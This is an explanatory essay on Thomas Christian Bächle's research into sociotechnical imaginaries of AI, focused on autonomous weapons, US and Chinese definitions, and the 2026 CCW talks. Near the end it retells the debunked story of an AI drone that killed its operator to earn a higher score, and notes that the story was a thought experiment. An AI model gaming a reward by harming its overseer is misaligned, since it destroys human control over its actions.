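# Thomas Christian Bächle's research on sociotechnical imaginaries of artificial intelligence

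## Sociotechnical imaginaries and how Bächle applies them to AI

Thomas Christian Bächle is a German media scholar who studies how people imagine artificial intelligence (AI) and how those ideas affect the technology itself. He studied media studies, American literature and political science in Bonn and Aberdeen, took a master's degree in digital media at Goldsmiths in London, and completed a doctorate in Bonn. His doctoral thesis was published in 2014 as *Mythos Algorithmus* ("the myth of the algorithm"). Much of his other work concerns humanoid robots. In *Theorising humanoid robots as media*, Bächle (2026) treats them as both an object and a source of imagination. He spent most of 2020 as a fellow at Waseda University in Tokyo, and his habilitation, the German post-doctoral thesis, compares Japanese and European interpretations of AI. He formerly led a research programme on the digital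 society at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, according to HIIG's profile page *Thomas Christian Bächle, Dr*. HIIG's staff list now gives his role as associated researcher. He became managing editor of the journal *Internet Policy Review* in April 2022, but the staff list now names someone else in that post. Also in April 2022, he joined a University of Bonn research group on autonomous weapons, part of a network that was funded until March 2026 and is described in Paderborn University's *Meaningful Human Control*.

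Bächle wrote much of his work on weapons with the political scientist Jascha Bareis. Bareis's dissertation, *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (2025), includes some of their joint texts and credits Bareis with about half of their 2022 article and about 65% of the introduction to their 2025 book. Bareis's listed contributions to the 2022 article are mainly the empirical research and the analysis of military doctrine, so much of its theory is presumably Bächle's.

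### A concept from the study of nuclear power

That theory rests on the "sociotechnical imaginary", a term from science and technology studies, the study of how science and society shape each other. Jasanoff and Kim (2009) introduced it in *Containing the Atom* to compare nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Both countries had long linked nuclear power to nationhood. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control and had to be contained, while the dominant idea in South Korea was "atoms for development". Jasanoff and Kim used this difference to explain why the two countries responded so differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the spread of the anti-nuclear movement. Liability rules reflected some of the difference. South Korea capped nuclear liability at about $6.2 million in 1975,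 and even after increases in 1987 and 2001, the cap was far below the American total of $10 billion.

The 2009 definition, which was limited to nations, described imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" reflected in how a nation designs and carries out its scientific or technological projects. In the opening chapter of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), a volume she edited with Kim, Jasanoff redefined them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Under this definition, the visions rest on a shared understanding of forms of social life that advances in science and technology make possible and that support those advances.

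The nuclear case illustrates the parts of this definition. "Collectively held" excludes a vision that only one person holds. "Institutionally stabilized" means that laws, agencies and budgets sustain the vision after its first promoters have left. In South Korea, for example, Park Chung Hee's authoritarian constitution of 1972 included a new article on promoting science and technology for the sake of the national economy. "Publicly performed" means that someone presents the vision to an audience, as President Eisenhower did in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations. "Desirable" makes the vision a judgement about what a good society looks like, which a forecast need not be. Jasanoff added that such shared hopes come with shared fears of the harm that innovation, or a failure to innovate, might do. Both fears apply to weapons at once, since a government can be afraid of autonomous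 weapons and also of being without them when others have them.

Bächle and Bareis are slightly inconsistent about the source of their definition. *"Autonomous weapons" as a geopolitical signifier in a national power play* (Bächle and Bareis, 2022) correctly credits Jasanoff with the "collectively held" wording, which is on page 4 of her 2015 chapter. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bareis and Bächle, 2025) credits it to page 120 of the 2009 paper. That page has the older, national definition, as quoted in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and WPR exploring connections* (Bacchi, 2022). The slip is small, but a reader who follows the 2025 reference will find a narrower concept than the one the book uses. According to *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 papers that use the concept, a main advance of the 2015 version is that companies, social movements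 and professional societies can have imaginaries too.

### From nuclear power to AI

Companies, ministries, laboratories and film studios all promote visions of a future with AI, whereas nuclear power in 1970s South Korea had one dominant promoter, the state. In 2021, Astrid Mager and Christian Katzenbach described imaginaries of digital technology as multiple, contested and commodified, meaning that several compete at the same time and technology firms sell theirs along with their products. Bächle and Bareis also treat the imaginary as an open and contested field, though the documents they analyse come from states.

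Bächle and Bareis draw on the sociologist Jens Beckert to link imagining to acting. Nobody can know whether an investment will pay off, so investors act on a story about the future as if it were true. Beckert calls such stories fictional expectations. Bächle and Bareis apply this idea to defence, where officials make decisions now based on scenarios about weapons that may never exist.

Some of the material in those scenarios is old. Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore traced the myth of the thinking machine through science magazines from the 1950s to the early 1970s, and found writers who assumed that the machines' current failings would soon disappear. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, objects in a passage quoted by Bareis to talk of AI as "a singular and autonomous agent" that outpaces policymakers and the public. Warnings can reinforce this idea as much as advertising does,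 because anyone who calls for a response to the power of AI repeats the claim that AI is one powerful thing. This is awkward for critics of the technology, including Bächle and Bareis.

Bareis had already applied the concept to civilian policy with Katzenbach in a 2021 article called "Talking AI into Being", which compared the national AI strategies of the United States, China, France and Germany. Richter (2026) summarises the result in *Negotiating the future of AI*, in a chapter written with Katzenbach and Mike Schäfer: the four countries' narratives about AI were very similar, but their imaginaries were very different. All four governments described AI as an unavoidable, disruptive technology and spoke of a race to master it, but each connected this story to its own picture of the good society. The strategies also allocated resources and set rules. The article's title refers to how a government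 helps to bring about the future it describes by publishing such a document.

Taken together, these pieces suggest a mechanism with four steps:

1. A term such as "AI" or "autonomous weapon" is too vague to settle what it refers to.
2. Imagination fills the gap, with material from fiction, older myths, scenarios and national self-images.
3. Institutions repeat the result in strategies, speeches and position papers, until people take it for granted.
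4. Money, policy and design follow, and may make part of the picture come true.

Bareis and Bächle explicitly state the first two steps, that ambiguity leaves "wide gaps of meaning" and that imagination fills them. Researchers can check much of the third step by reading documents. The fourth step makes imaginaries matter, but it has the weakest evidence. The four-country comparison shows that governments set out visions and commitments in the same strategies, but not that the visions produced the spending. A government that had already decided to fund AI for trade or security reasons would also want an attractive story to go with the budget.

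### Whose vision, and what effect?

Much of the criticism of the concept concerns the word "collective". The word was not there from the start. In an earlier grant proposal, *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling wrote simply of "imagined forms of social life and social order". Bacchi, a scholar of policy analysis, asks which collective is doing the imagining, and worries that the concept makes beliefs look more uniform than they are. In *The voyages of concepts*, Carrigan (2021) raises a related doubt about scale. Carrigan sees little trouble with the philosopher Charles Taylor's "social imaginaries" of modernity as a whole, but does see trouble when researchers apply the idea to something smaller. For example, a handful of officials may have drafted a defence ministry's position paper, so it is weak evidence of what soldiers, engineers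 or voters think.

Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society defends the concept in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, denying that there is one correct unit of analysis. States matter, but so do foundations, technology companies, environmental groups and professions. An individual's vision becomes a sociotechnical imaginary only when others adopt it and people start working to make it real.

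This is a fair reply to Bacchi, since researchers can look for who else took up the vision and what they did about it. But it makes the effects of imaginaries harder to establish. If a vision only qualifies as an imaginary once people act on it, the definition guarantees that every imaginary comes with action, so finding that action doesn't show that the imaginary had an effect.

One way around this is to study visions that failed. Hendriks and colleagues describe Christiansen and Carton's work on negative emissions technologies, which remove carbon dioxide from the air. In Sweden, technical experts and some policymakers backed them strongly, but the vision did not resonate with the wider public and never became established. Stephen Hilgartner calls the futures that small elites promote "vanguard visions", and only some of them become collective. By studying both kinds, researchers can at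 least ask what made the difference. Another way is to compare countries, as Jasanoff and Kim did. Their comparison of two countries is limited, since the United States and South Korea also differed in wealth and political regime.

Measuring imaginaries is also a problem. Richter and co-authors find that studies apply the concept empirically in vague and very different ways. They suggest recording who promotes an imaginary, which aspect of AI it concerns, why the imagined future is supposed to be desirable, how far away and how certain that future is, and whom it would affect. Two researchers could use this scheme to check whether they find the same imaginary in the same document, though it would not prove that imaginaries have effects.

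Hendriks and colleagues distinguish imaginaries from expectations, which people construct strategically to attract attention and investment. Imaginaries are supposed to be broader and less instrumental. This distinction poses a difficulty for Bächle and Bareis, because the states in their account deliberately exploit the ambiguity of "autonomous weapons" to deter or confuse rivals. A ministry may use a vision as a tactic without anybody holding it. Bareis seems to have come to a similar view, since the dissertation concludes that words like "vision" and "imaginary" do not adequately describe how people anticipate the future, and turns to the concept of hype.

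### The vocabulary of autonomous weapons

Bächle tests these ideas mainly on weapons, where the definitions are part of the dispute. The most common definition of an autonomous weapon system (AWS) is functional, covering any weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses a version of this definition, and the International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similar one. Some speakers add "lethal", giving the acronym LAWS. Bächle and Bareis note that this addition brings to mind the "killer robots" of popular culture. In the wider debate, they find the term applied to anything from landmines and combat drones to humanoid robot soldiers and computer viruses.

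In both 2022 and 2025, they wrote that fully autonomous weapons, completely beyond human control, were largely a conceptual possibility and not a military reality. That depends a good deal on the definition of autonomy. Some existing systems automatically fire back at the source of incoming munitions, and the political scientist Frank Sauer, whom they quote, points out that these systems already raise questions relevant to the autonomy debate.

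Another approach sorts weapons by what the human does. With a human "in the loop", the weapon acts only when a person initiates the action. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself but a person can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", it needs no human control, although people usually still monitor it. The American definition explicitly includes weapons whose operators can override them, so a system with a human on the loop can still count as autonomous under it.

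"Autonomy" is ambiguous, even among engineers. Bächle and Bareis take from Bradshaw and colleagues a distinction between self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine can have either without the other. A drone that has lost its radio link is free of outside control but may be unable to cope alone, while one that could complete a mission unaided may still have to wait for an operator's permission at every stage. Bradshaw and colleagues also call "autonomous system" a misnomer in the strict sense, because nothing is completely independent of its surroundings. Bächle's later work on relational autonomy starts from a similar idea.

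Many diplomats and campaigners want to require "meaningful human control" over all weapons, but there is no agreed definition of the phrase. The University of Bonn's *Scenarios of Interaction*, which presents a project Bächle worked on in Bonn, says that the phrase has a calming effect on public debate and that the criteria for "meaningful" often remain vague.

States negotiate over these terms in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its member states put autonomous weapons on the agenda for 2014. In 2019 they adopted eleven voluntary guiding principles, and in early 2022, when Bächle and Bareis finished their article, they were still trying to turn these into a working framework. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a result. A government that doesn't want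 binding rules can therefore prevent them without opposing them openly, by continuing to dispute what an autonomous weapon is. Bächle and Bareis interpret the conflicting American and Chinese definitions in this way.

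## The 2022 study of American and Chinese military documents

The conflicting definitions in Geneva are central to Bächle and Bareis's 2022 article. They argue that "autonomous weapon" is a geopolitical signifier, a term loose enough for a state to give it whatever meaning helps it look strong, claim legitimacy or confuse a rival.

### The documents

The study examines 38 documents, 25 American and 13 Chinese, dating from March 2011 to April 2022. Twelve are statements or position papers for the CCW talks, nine of them American. The other 26 are speeches, directives, strategies and white papers from outside the talks. The selection is a bit loose, since it includes two non-military American documents, a policy on self-driving cars and the Department of Homeland Security's AI strategy.

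Bächle and Bareis read these texts interpretively, asking how each government defines the technology and portrays itself and its rivals. They describe no coding scheme, so another researcher could pick different quotations from the same documents.

They chose these two states because each sees itself as a leading power and the other as its antagonist, and because their self-images differ so much. They contrast American exceptionalism with the Chinese ideal of a harmonious, stable society. They hoped the contrast would also help sort out the many positions of European states. They leave out other countries they acknowledge matter, including Russia and Israel.

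Neither author speaks Chinese. They used only official documents with adequate translations, and argue that this suits their purpose because such texts deliberately address allies and adversaries abroad. That is reasonable for a study of signalling, but less so for claims about a vision that people in China collectively hold, because those people mostly read other things. Relying on translations is also a problem when the argument depends on the connotations of a single English word, as it does with one of China's criteria for autonomous weapons.

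### A slipping lead and a rising power

In the American documents, officials describe a shrinking technological lead. The main example is the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep the armed forces ahead through new technology. Setting out the strategy in a January 2015 speech, the Deputy Secretary of Defense warned that the country's "technological overmatch" was eroding, and with it the ability to deter adversaries, and said "we simply cannot allow that to happen." The Pentagon later presented technology as the remedy in its strategies for AI, data and digital modernisation. In a March 2018 paper for the CCW, the United States also argued that autonomous weapons could save lives by making commanders more aware of civilians and strikes more accurate. Bächle and Bareis object that this equates military progress with humanitarian progress.

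China's narrative is the opposite, a rise from underdog to assertive power. In 2003 the Communist Party and the army announced the "Three Warfares", a doctrine for winning conflicts without fighting. Psychological warfare disrupts an opponent's decisions, media warfare shapes opinion at home and abroad, and legal warfare, or "lawfare", exploits loopholes and vague concepts in international law. The doctrine came alongside *shashoujian*, a "trump card" approach of developing the few weapons an enemy fears most instead of competing everywhere.

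By 2017 the tone had changed, and the national AI plan aimed to build a "first-mover advantage". The 2019 defence white paper combined a promise never to seek hegemony with firm claims to Taiwan and to maritime territory. Bächle and Bareis write that the program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, which 280 million people in China watched live, "may well have contributed" to the change in tone. Some writers call the match China's "Sputnik moment".

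The evidence for the two doctrines is uneven. Bächle and Bareis quote officials on the American doctrine, but for the Three Warfares they rely on outside analyses, including a 2013 report that Stefan Halper prepared for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. The idea that China is deliberately vague about law, which is important to their argument, therefore comes partly from work commissioned by China's main rival.

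### One bar too low, the other too high

Bächle and Bareis object that the functional definition of an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's 2012 directive is far too broad. Almost any machine that carries on with a task after someone switches it on would qualify, which reduces autonomy to automation. Their best example is Phalanx, a naval gun that shoots at incoming missiles and aircraft. It searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses whether it has destroyed the target, so under the directive's wording the United States has had autonomous weapons since the 1980s. Phalanx raised hardly any regulatory concern when it was introduced.

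The directive is broad, but it classes a weapon as merely "semi-autonomous" if it engages targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. This category covers the LRASM, a stealthy anti-ship missile that can travel about 500 nautical miles to its target and that many experts would call autonomous. The definition also does not distinguish an old automatic gun from a machine-learning system whose behaviour its operators may be unable to predict or explain.

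China set out its own definition in a position paper of April 2018. Lethal autonomous weapons, it said, should have at least five characteristics:

1. Lethality, meaning a payload sufficient to kill.
2. Autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task.
3. Impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
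5. Evolution, meaning that it learns from its environment and expands its functions beyond human expectations.

Bächle and Bareis call the third criterion absurd because every machine depends on energy, infrastructure and supervision. That seems too strong, since a torpedo without a guidance link can't be called back either, and nobody considers it science fiction. The Chinese category is almost empty because a weapon must meet all five criteria at once. The fourth criterion narrows it further in practice, since the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons and a ban on these would add little. Bächle and Bareis's reading of "evolution" as a fantasy of organic, self-reproducing machinery is also doubtful without a look at the Chinese term.

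The two definitions produce what Bächle and Bareis call a double bind, in which development continues whichever definition is used. If autonomy is a matter of degree and depends on context, new weapons look like a continuation of old ones that nobody worried about, so there seems to be no reason to regulate them. If autonomy means complete independence from people and surroundings, autonomous weapons do not exist, so there is nothing to regulate.

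The argument is more convincing for China than for the United States. A ban on weapons that meet China's criteria would require China to give up almost nothing. But a ban on everything that meets the American definition would be strict enough to remove Phalanx from ships. A broad definition protects development only if states refuse to restrict weapons they already rely on, and they would refuse because of their interests, not because of the definition.

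Germany's criterion for autonomy was as demanding as China's. In April 2018 its delegation told the CCW that the ability to learn and "develop self-awareness" was an indispensable attribute of an autonomous system. Bächle and Bareis mention this in a footnote, as a step even further into science fiction. It deserves more attention because it complicates their inference about China. They don't suggest that Germany was practising lawfare, so a delegation can evidently propose an impossible criterion for another reason, such as a philosophical idea of what autonomy means.

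Bächle and Bareis criticise Germany and France for proposing in 2017 to end the talks with a declaration that would not be legally binding. They call such declarations a "fig leaf strategy", in which humane language makes soft regulation look legitimate. They also note that the United States used the proposal to promote its own non-binding code of conduct.

### Congressional briefings read as government policy

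The article's weakest claim is that the American position hardened between 2020 and 2022. It depends on four papers: two editions of a "Defense Primer" on autonomous weapons, from December 2020 and November 2021, a December 2021 paper on the international discussions, and an April 2022 survey of emerging military technologies. All four are briefings by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress and does not speak for the government. Bächle and Bareis attribute the papers to "the US Congress" or "the USA", although one of their footnotes correctly names the research service when citing the 2020 primer.

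According to the 2020 primer, the United States might be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if "potential U.S. adversaries" did so. The 2021 edition changed the phrase to "U.S. competitors", which Bächle and Bareis see as a carefully orchestrated tightening of rhetoric. But a research service made the edit, and "competitors" is if anything the milder word. They also treat a remark about China's "strategic ambiguity" as the first open American admission that the talks are a power play. But the briefing was reporting what "some analysts" had argued, and the phrase appears in the title of a 2018 article by the analyst Elsa Kania that Bächle and Bareis cite.

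The most serious case is a sentence in the 2022 survey, which says that human judgement over the use of force does not require manual "control" of the weapon but broader involvement in decisions about its use. Bächle and Bareis conclude that the United States was weakening its standards. But the 2012 directive already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", not control. Bächle and Bareis also list a paper on human-machine interaction that the United States gave the CCW in August 2018. If that paper already separated judgement from manual control, as seems likely, the 2022 survey was describing a position nearly four years old. Settling this would require comparing the texts, but the article does not show that American standards weakened in 2022.

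The story of eroding superiority survives this criticism, because it comes from the Pentagon's own speeches and strategies.

### Intent and belief

Bächle and Bareis repeatedly write that states exploit ambiguity deliberately. The documents show that the definitions leave room for development, but not that states intended this. Showing intent would require evidence such as drafting records, instructions to delegations or testimony from people who were present. A vague text can also result from compromise between ministries or from confusion about a difficult word.

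A vision can probably be collectively held and also used as a tactic. A politician may appeal to patriotism for tactical reasons and be patriotic too, and the appeal works only because the audience cares. Bächle and Bareis make a similar point when they argue that the two rivals need motifs that both recognise in order to signal to each other.

The article puts the belief that technological superiority keeps a nation safe and China's five criteria under one concept, but it would help to separate them. The belief recurs for years in speeches and strategies on both sides, and officials seem to really hold it. The criteria look more like a negotiating position, so one can accept the belief as an imaginary without treating the criteria as part of it.

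### What has happened since

Later evidence on China mostly supports the 2022 study's reading. In a working paper for the CCW later that year, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which it defined by the same five characteristics, and "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can always suspend them. Bächle and Bareis had inferred something close to this, that the extreme definition makes any weapon that doesn't meet it look legitimate. China has also kept developing autonomous weapons. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes a Georgetown University analysis of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests since 2022, which found prototypes of AI that can pilot unmanned combat vehicles and identify and strike targets.

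Research on China's domestic debate fills part of the language gap. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) examined official, military and academic sources and found three principles. Chinese writers prefer an ethics based on national sovereignty to a universal one, insist on human control led by the Party, and use ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation with national security. The use of ambiguity supports Bächle and Bareis's argument well. They did not consider, however, that a party determined to command its army has its own reasons to reject a weapon nobody can stop. The insistence on Party control suggests that it does, so the third criterion of 2018 may have been sincere as well as convenient.

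The American record fits less well, because the Pentagon kept both the core of the definition and the requirement of appropriate human judgement when it revised its directive in January 2023. The revision would have been the obvious time to lower its standards if Washington had been doing so since 2021.

The American position did harden later. According to Hiebert, the government vowed in its 2025 National Security Strategy that America would dominate autonomous weapons, and in a January 2026 memo the Pentagon foresaw AI agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". In February the Pentagon blacklisted the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons. In June President Trump ordered an update of the 2023 directive within 90 days. Tan (2026), relaying the *Washington Post* in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* for the Chinese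 state news agency Xinhua, reported that none had appeared by late September. These moves fit the picture of a power anxious to keep its lead, but they owe little to semantic manoeuvres, because the government stated its aims openly.

### The talks in 2026

A simpler explanation for the deadlock in Geneva is that states with advanced weapons programmes do not want binding limits, and the consensus rule gives each of them a veto. The 2026 talks are a fairly good test of this, because they failed even after the states had agreed on a description of the weapons.

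On 4 September the CCW's expert group adopted a report by consensus, so neither the United States nor China blocked it. The passage that the legal scholar Aurel Sari discusses in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. This is much closer to the American definition than to the Chinese one. It does not require the weapon to be unstoppable or to evolve, and Phalanx might well fit when it fires at a crewed aircraft.

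The states agree on less than it appears. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which would have excluded, for instance, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery able to fire without it. The final text only requires components "operating together". Sari thinks this could cover parts of a wide sensor network merely because they might contribute to an attack, and expects such questions to return in any negotiation. The chair defended the change as a way to avoid words that delegations might understand differently. Loose wording helped the states to agree here, whereas Bächle and Bareis mainly describe it as an obstacle.

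Tan's report also contains the kind of evidence about intent that the 2022 article lacked. In a closed meeting on the last day, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed from the text, including requirements that systems work predictably and reliably and that people review targets an AI system has identified. Each side brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The diplomats changed the wording deliberately, but they did so by deleting clear obligations rather than by keeping a definition vague.

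By then, more than 70 states backed the draft text as a basis for treaty negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling on the CCW to move to negotiations. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

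The CCW's review conference in November was supposed to reach a decision. Løvold (2026), who writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, gives a detailed account of the final night's drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the result was two more years of discussion, with a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules.

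Bächle and Bareis would recognise a fight over a single verb, but in Løvold's account the final dispute was about whether to make law at all, not about what counts as autonomous. Interests and the veto explain that night well enough. Imaginaries may still help to explain the interests, for instance why governments believe that these weapons will decide future wars, but that is a more modest role than the article gives them. Bächle and Bareis studied only the United States and China, so their article does not cover Russia, the state that held out longest.

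Accounts differ on how far the United States shared the blame. Løvold describes both Russia and the United States as gradually weakening the text. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), diplomats quoted by the *Guardian* said Russia filibustered while American delegates sought a consensus statement.

The same summary lists China among the states that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol. On the 2022 reading, this committed China to little, since it could expect other states to use the veto, and it had earlier joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain. But China had by then allowed a description of the weapons that left out its most extreme criteria, which would be unexpected if its strategy were to define the problem away.

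The evidence on France and Germany conflicts. On 22 October, both were in a group of 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). This went well beyond the voluntary declaration they favoured in 2017. A month later, however, Bot Mutiny listed both among the countries that resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement, so the fig-leaf criticism may still apply.

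## The 2025 book on fact and fiction in autonomous weapons

The 2022 article covered only what two governments had written. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, an open-access collection of twelve chapters and an introduction, Bareis and Bächle add films, war games, news coverage and opinion surveys, as well as countries such as India and Japan.

### From imaginaries to "realities"

Bareis and Bächle call their subject "realities", which they describe as connected to sociotechnical imaginaries but not identical with them. Realities also include things that nobody put forward as a vision of the future, such as drone footage on television, a control interface inspired by computer games, or a simulation in which officers act as if a future weapon already existed. They argue that military drones, though typically remote-controlled, have made it possible to imagine machines that decide to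 kill by themselves. They also stress that realities differ between cultures, so the American or European "killer robot" should not stand for the whole world's idea of autonomous weapons.

The concept of an imaginary is built on desirable futures, so it has little room for the future in *The Terminator*, which hardly anyone desires. Film monsters, sailors' jokes and enemy scenarios fit more easily under the wider term "realities", but that term excludes very little. A researcher studying an imaginary can ask whether institutions sustain it, while Bareis and Bächle offer no comparable test for realities.

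They call their method second-order analysis. A first-order analysis would ask, in their example, which moral questions automated killing machines raise. They ask instead how the ethical debate helps to create and spread a particular idea of the weapon. The reasoning seems to be that anyone who asks whether a machine may decide to kill has to assume that the machine can decide. After enough conferences and articles, journalists and officials take that assumption for granted.

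Bareis and Bächle treat defenders of the weapons in the same way. The roboticist Ronald Arkin is known for arguing that autonomous weapons could be fairer or more just. They ask what makes it possible to present an instrument of killing as ethical. That is a good question, but answering it wouldn't show whether Arkin is right, which matters more to the civilians affected.

They also observe that critics insist on human control more for autonomous weapons than for anti-personnel landmines, and they suggest this is partly because autonomous weapons are new. Landmines are a poor example, since most states have joined the 1997 treaty that bans them.

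### How fiction gets in

The introduction contains many cases where fact and fiction mix, and the evidence for their effects varies a lot.

One case is secrecy. President Eisenhower founded DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. In 2018, protests by Google employees revealed that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under the name Project Maven. Bareis and Bächle infer that such concealment invites rumour and fascination, and that the arms industry thrives on both. This is plausible, but Maven is an odd example, because it turned out to be a fairly mundane tool for analysing images, and Google's staff protested against it rather than admiring it. DARPA also calls itself "the initiator, not the victim" of technological surprises in a promotional video, so the fascination may come as much from publicity as from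 secrecy.

Bareis and Bächle also write that fictional killing machines have a lasting influence on how the public and politicians see autonomous weapons. Ernst and Bächle (2019), in *Autonomous weapons*, illustrated this with three pictures side by side: the Phalanx naval gun, a robot from the *Terminator* series called the T-1, and the humanoid T-800. A viewer can imagine the real weapon turning into the Terminator step by step. The pictures show that people could make this connection, but they aren't evidence that many have. *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 campaign film about swarms of small killer drones, is a clearer case because its makers openly wanted to influence policy, though that doesn't mean they succeeded.

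Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested part of this claim in a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans, which they describe for Good Authority. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference to people's attitudes, and neither did reminding them of science-fiction films by asking about the films first. Only the most devoted science-fiction fans were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially after such a reminder. However, the experiment measured the effect of a word and a reminder, and almost everyone in the sample had presumably known about *The Terminator* for years. It is therefore evidence against the idea that campaigners frighten people with a label, but weaker evidence about slow cultural influence.

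In a chapter of the book, Teresa Heffernan argues that people who read fiction about thinking machines as a literal forecast miss its subject. She reads works from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* to *The Terminator* as linking the worship of technology to a profit-seeking war industry.

Bareis and Bächle also say that cultural references in the names of military systems serve political and public communication, and mystify the technology as a side effect. The Phalanx gun is named after the ancient Greek formation of spearmen, and navy crews nicknamed it R2-D2 because it looks like the *Star Wars* droid. Israel's army calls one of its targeting systems Habsora, "the gospel". But the only reason Bareis and Bächle give for the R2-D2 nickname is the gun's appearance, and a joke among sailors is not strategic communication. For Habsora, they cite no record of why the army chose the name, and no evidence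 that anybody trusts the system more because of it.

They also blur the distinction between Habsora and Lavender, a system that reportedly scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for *+972 Magazine*, which they cite, describes two separate systems, with Habsora marking buildings and Lavender marking people. That difference matters more than Habsora's biblical name when assessing the danger to civilians.

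The best-documented route from fiction to military planning is red teaming. The term usually means playing the enemy to test a plan, but Bareis and Bächle use it for feeding invented futures into real decisions. France's defence ministry, for instance, has employed science-fiction writers to do this. War games, which go back at least to the nineteenth century, do something similar, and some now use large language models. The link between fiction and planners is direct in these cases because the planners ordered the fiction themselves. However, the introduction gives no example of a purchase or a doctrine that turned out differently as a result.

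### Caution in Chinese state media

*Showcasing power, performing responsibility?* (Bächle and Liu 2025) examines China again, using a different kind of source. Bächle and Xiran Liu, then a master's student in Zurich, collected about 50 articles on military AI that Chinese state media had published between 2017 and 2024. They searched *People's Daily Online*, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, and other state outlets for the Chinese terms for "military AI", "autonomous weapon" and "unmanned system". They analysed the articles qualitatively and translated them themselves, which avoids one weakness of the 2022 study.

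The coverage was sparse and mostly cautious, and the caution grew. In November 2018, after President Xi Jinping had urged scientists to explore AI boldly, the army's newspaper still warned that excessive worry could hold the technology back. By 2023 and 2024, articles about the risks dominated. State media presented China as a responsible power that wants regulation, and discussed military AI mainly as something other countries do. By Bächle and Liu's rough count, at least a third of the articles from 2023 and 2024 on *People's Daily Online* dealt with the American military, often very critically. When South Africa, a friendly country, opened a defence AI centre, *China Military* reported it encouragingly and left out the risks.

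According to the chapter, the Chinese word for "autonomous", *zizhu*, can also mean self-reliant, and state media often use it to praise China for developing weapons on its own. A foreign analyst relying on a rough translation could mistake pride in domestic industry for a boast about weapons that choose their own targets.

Bächle and Liu contrast the cautious coverage with China's military investments and with shows of strength, such as a robot dog carrying an automatic rifle at a 2024 exercise with Cambodia. They conclude that there is a gap between performing responsibility and using AI to intimidate. They suggest that this contradiction may itself be a kind of psychological warfare, because it leaves rivals unsure what China can do.

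Only the first half of this contrast comes from the 50 articles, which contain very little boasting about military AI. The evidence for intimidation comes from elsewhere. Even coverage of the big National Day parade in 2019 mentioned "unmanned" equipment but not AI. The search terms may also have shaped the result. If Chinese outlets avoid the phrase "military AI" for Chinese weapons, a search for it will mainly find articles about foreign ones, and adding "unmanned system" only partly corrects this.

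The idea of psychological warfare is even harder to test. If caution and boasting both count as signs of it, it is hard to think of any coverage that wouldn't count. Bächle and Liu themselves also mention a less strategic explanation for the growing caution, namely that by 2023 the technology was more concrete and its risks were easier to see.

One of the articles contains a better example of fiction turning into fact than anything in the introduction. In September 2023, the army's newspaper published a story from a conference in Britain about an AI-powered drone that had killed its operator to get a higher score. This never happened, and the American colonel who had told the story later said that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment. Bächle and Liu retell the case without mentioning this.

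### Which stories people in India know

Most claims about the power of *The Terminator* concern the English-speaking West. For their chapter *From the Reel to the Real*, Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan had the polling company YouGov put ten questions to 510 adults in India in January 2023. They described four kinds of story about AI in war, adapted from a catalogue that Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal had drawn from more than 300 mostly Western works:

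- Dominance: AI produces smarter weapons, which can attack people or protect them.
- Uprising: a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its creators.
- Alienation: AI raises doubts about what it means to be human.
- Gratification: AI provides friendship, service and guardianship.

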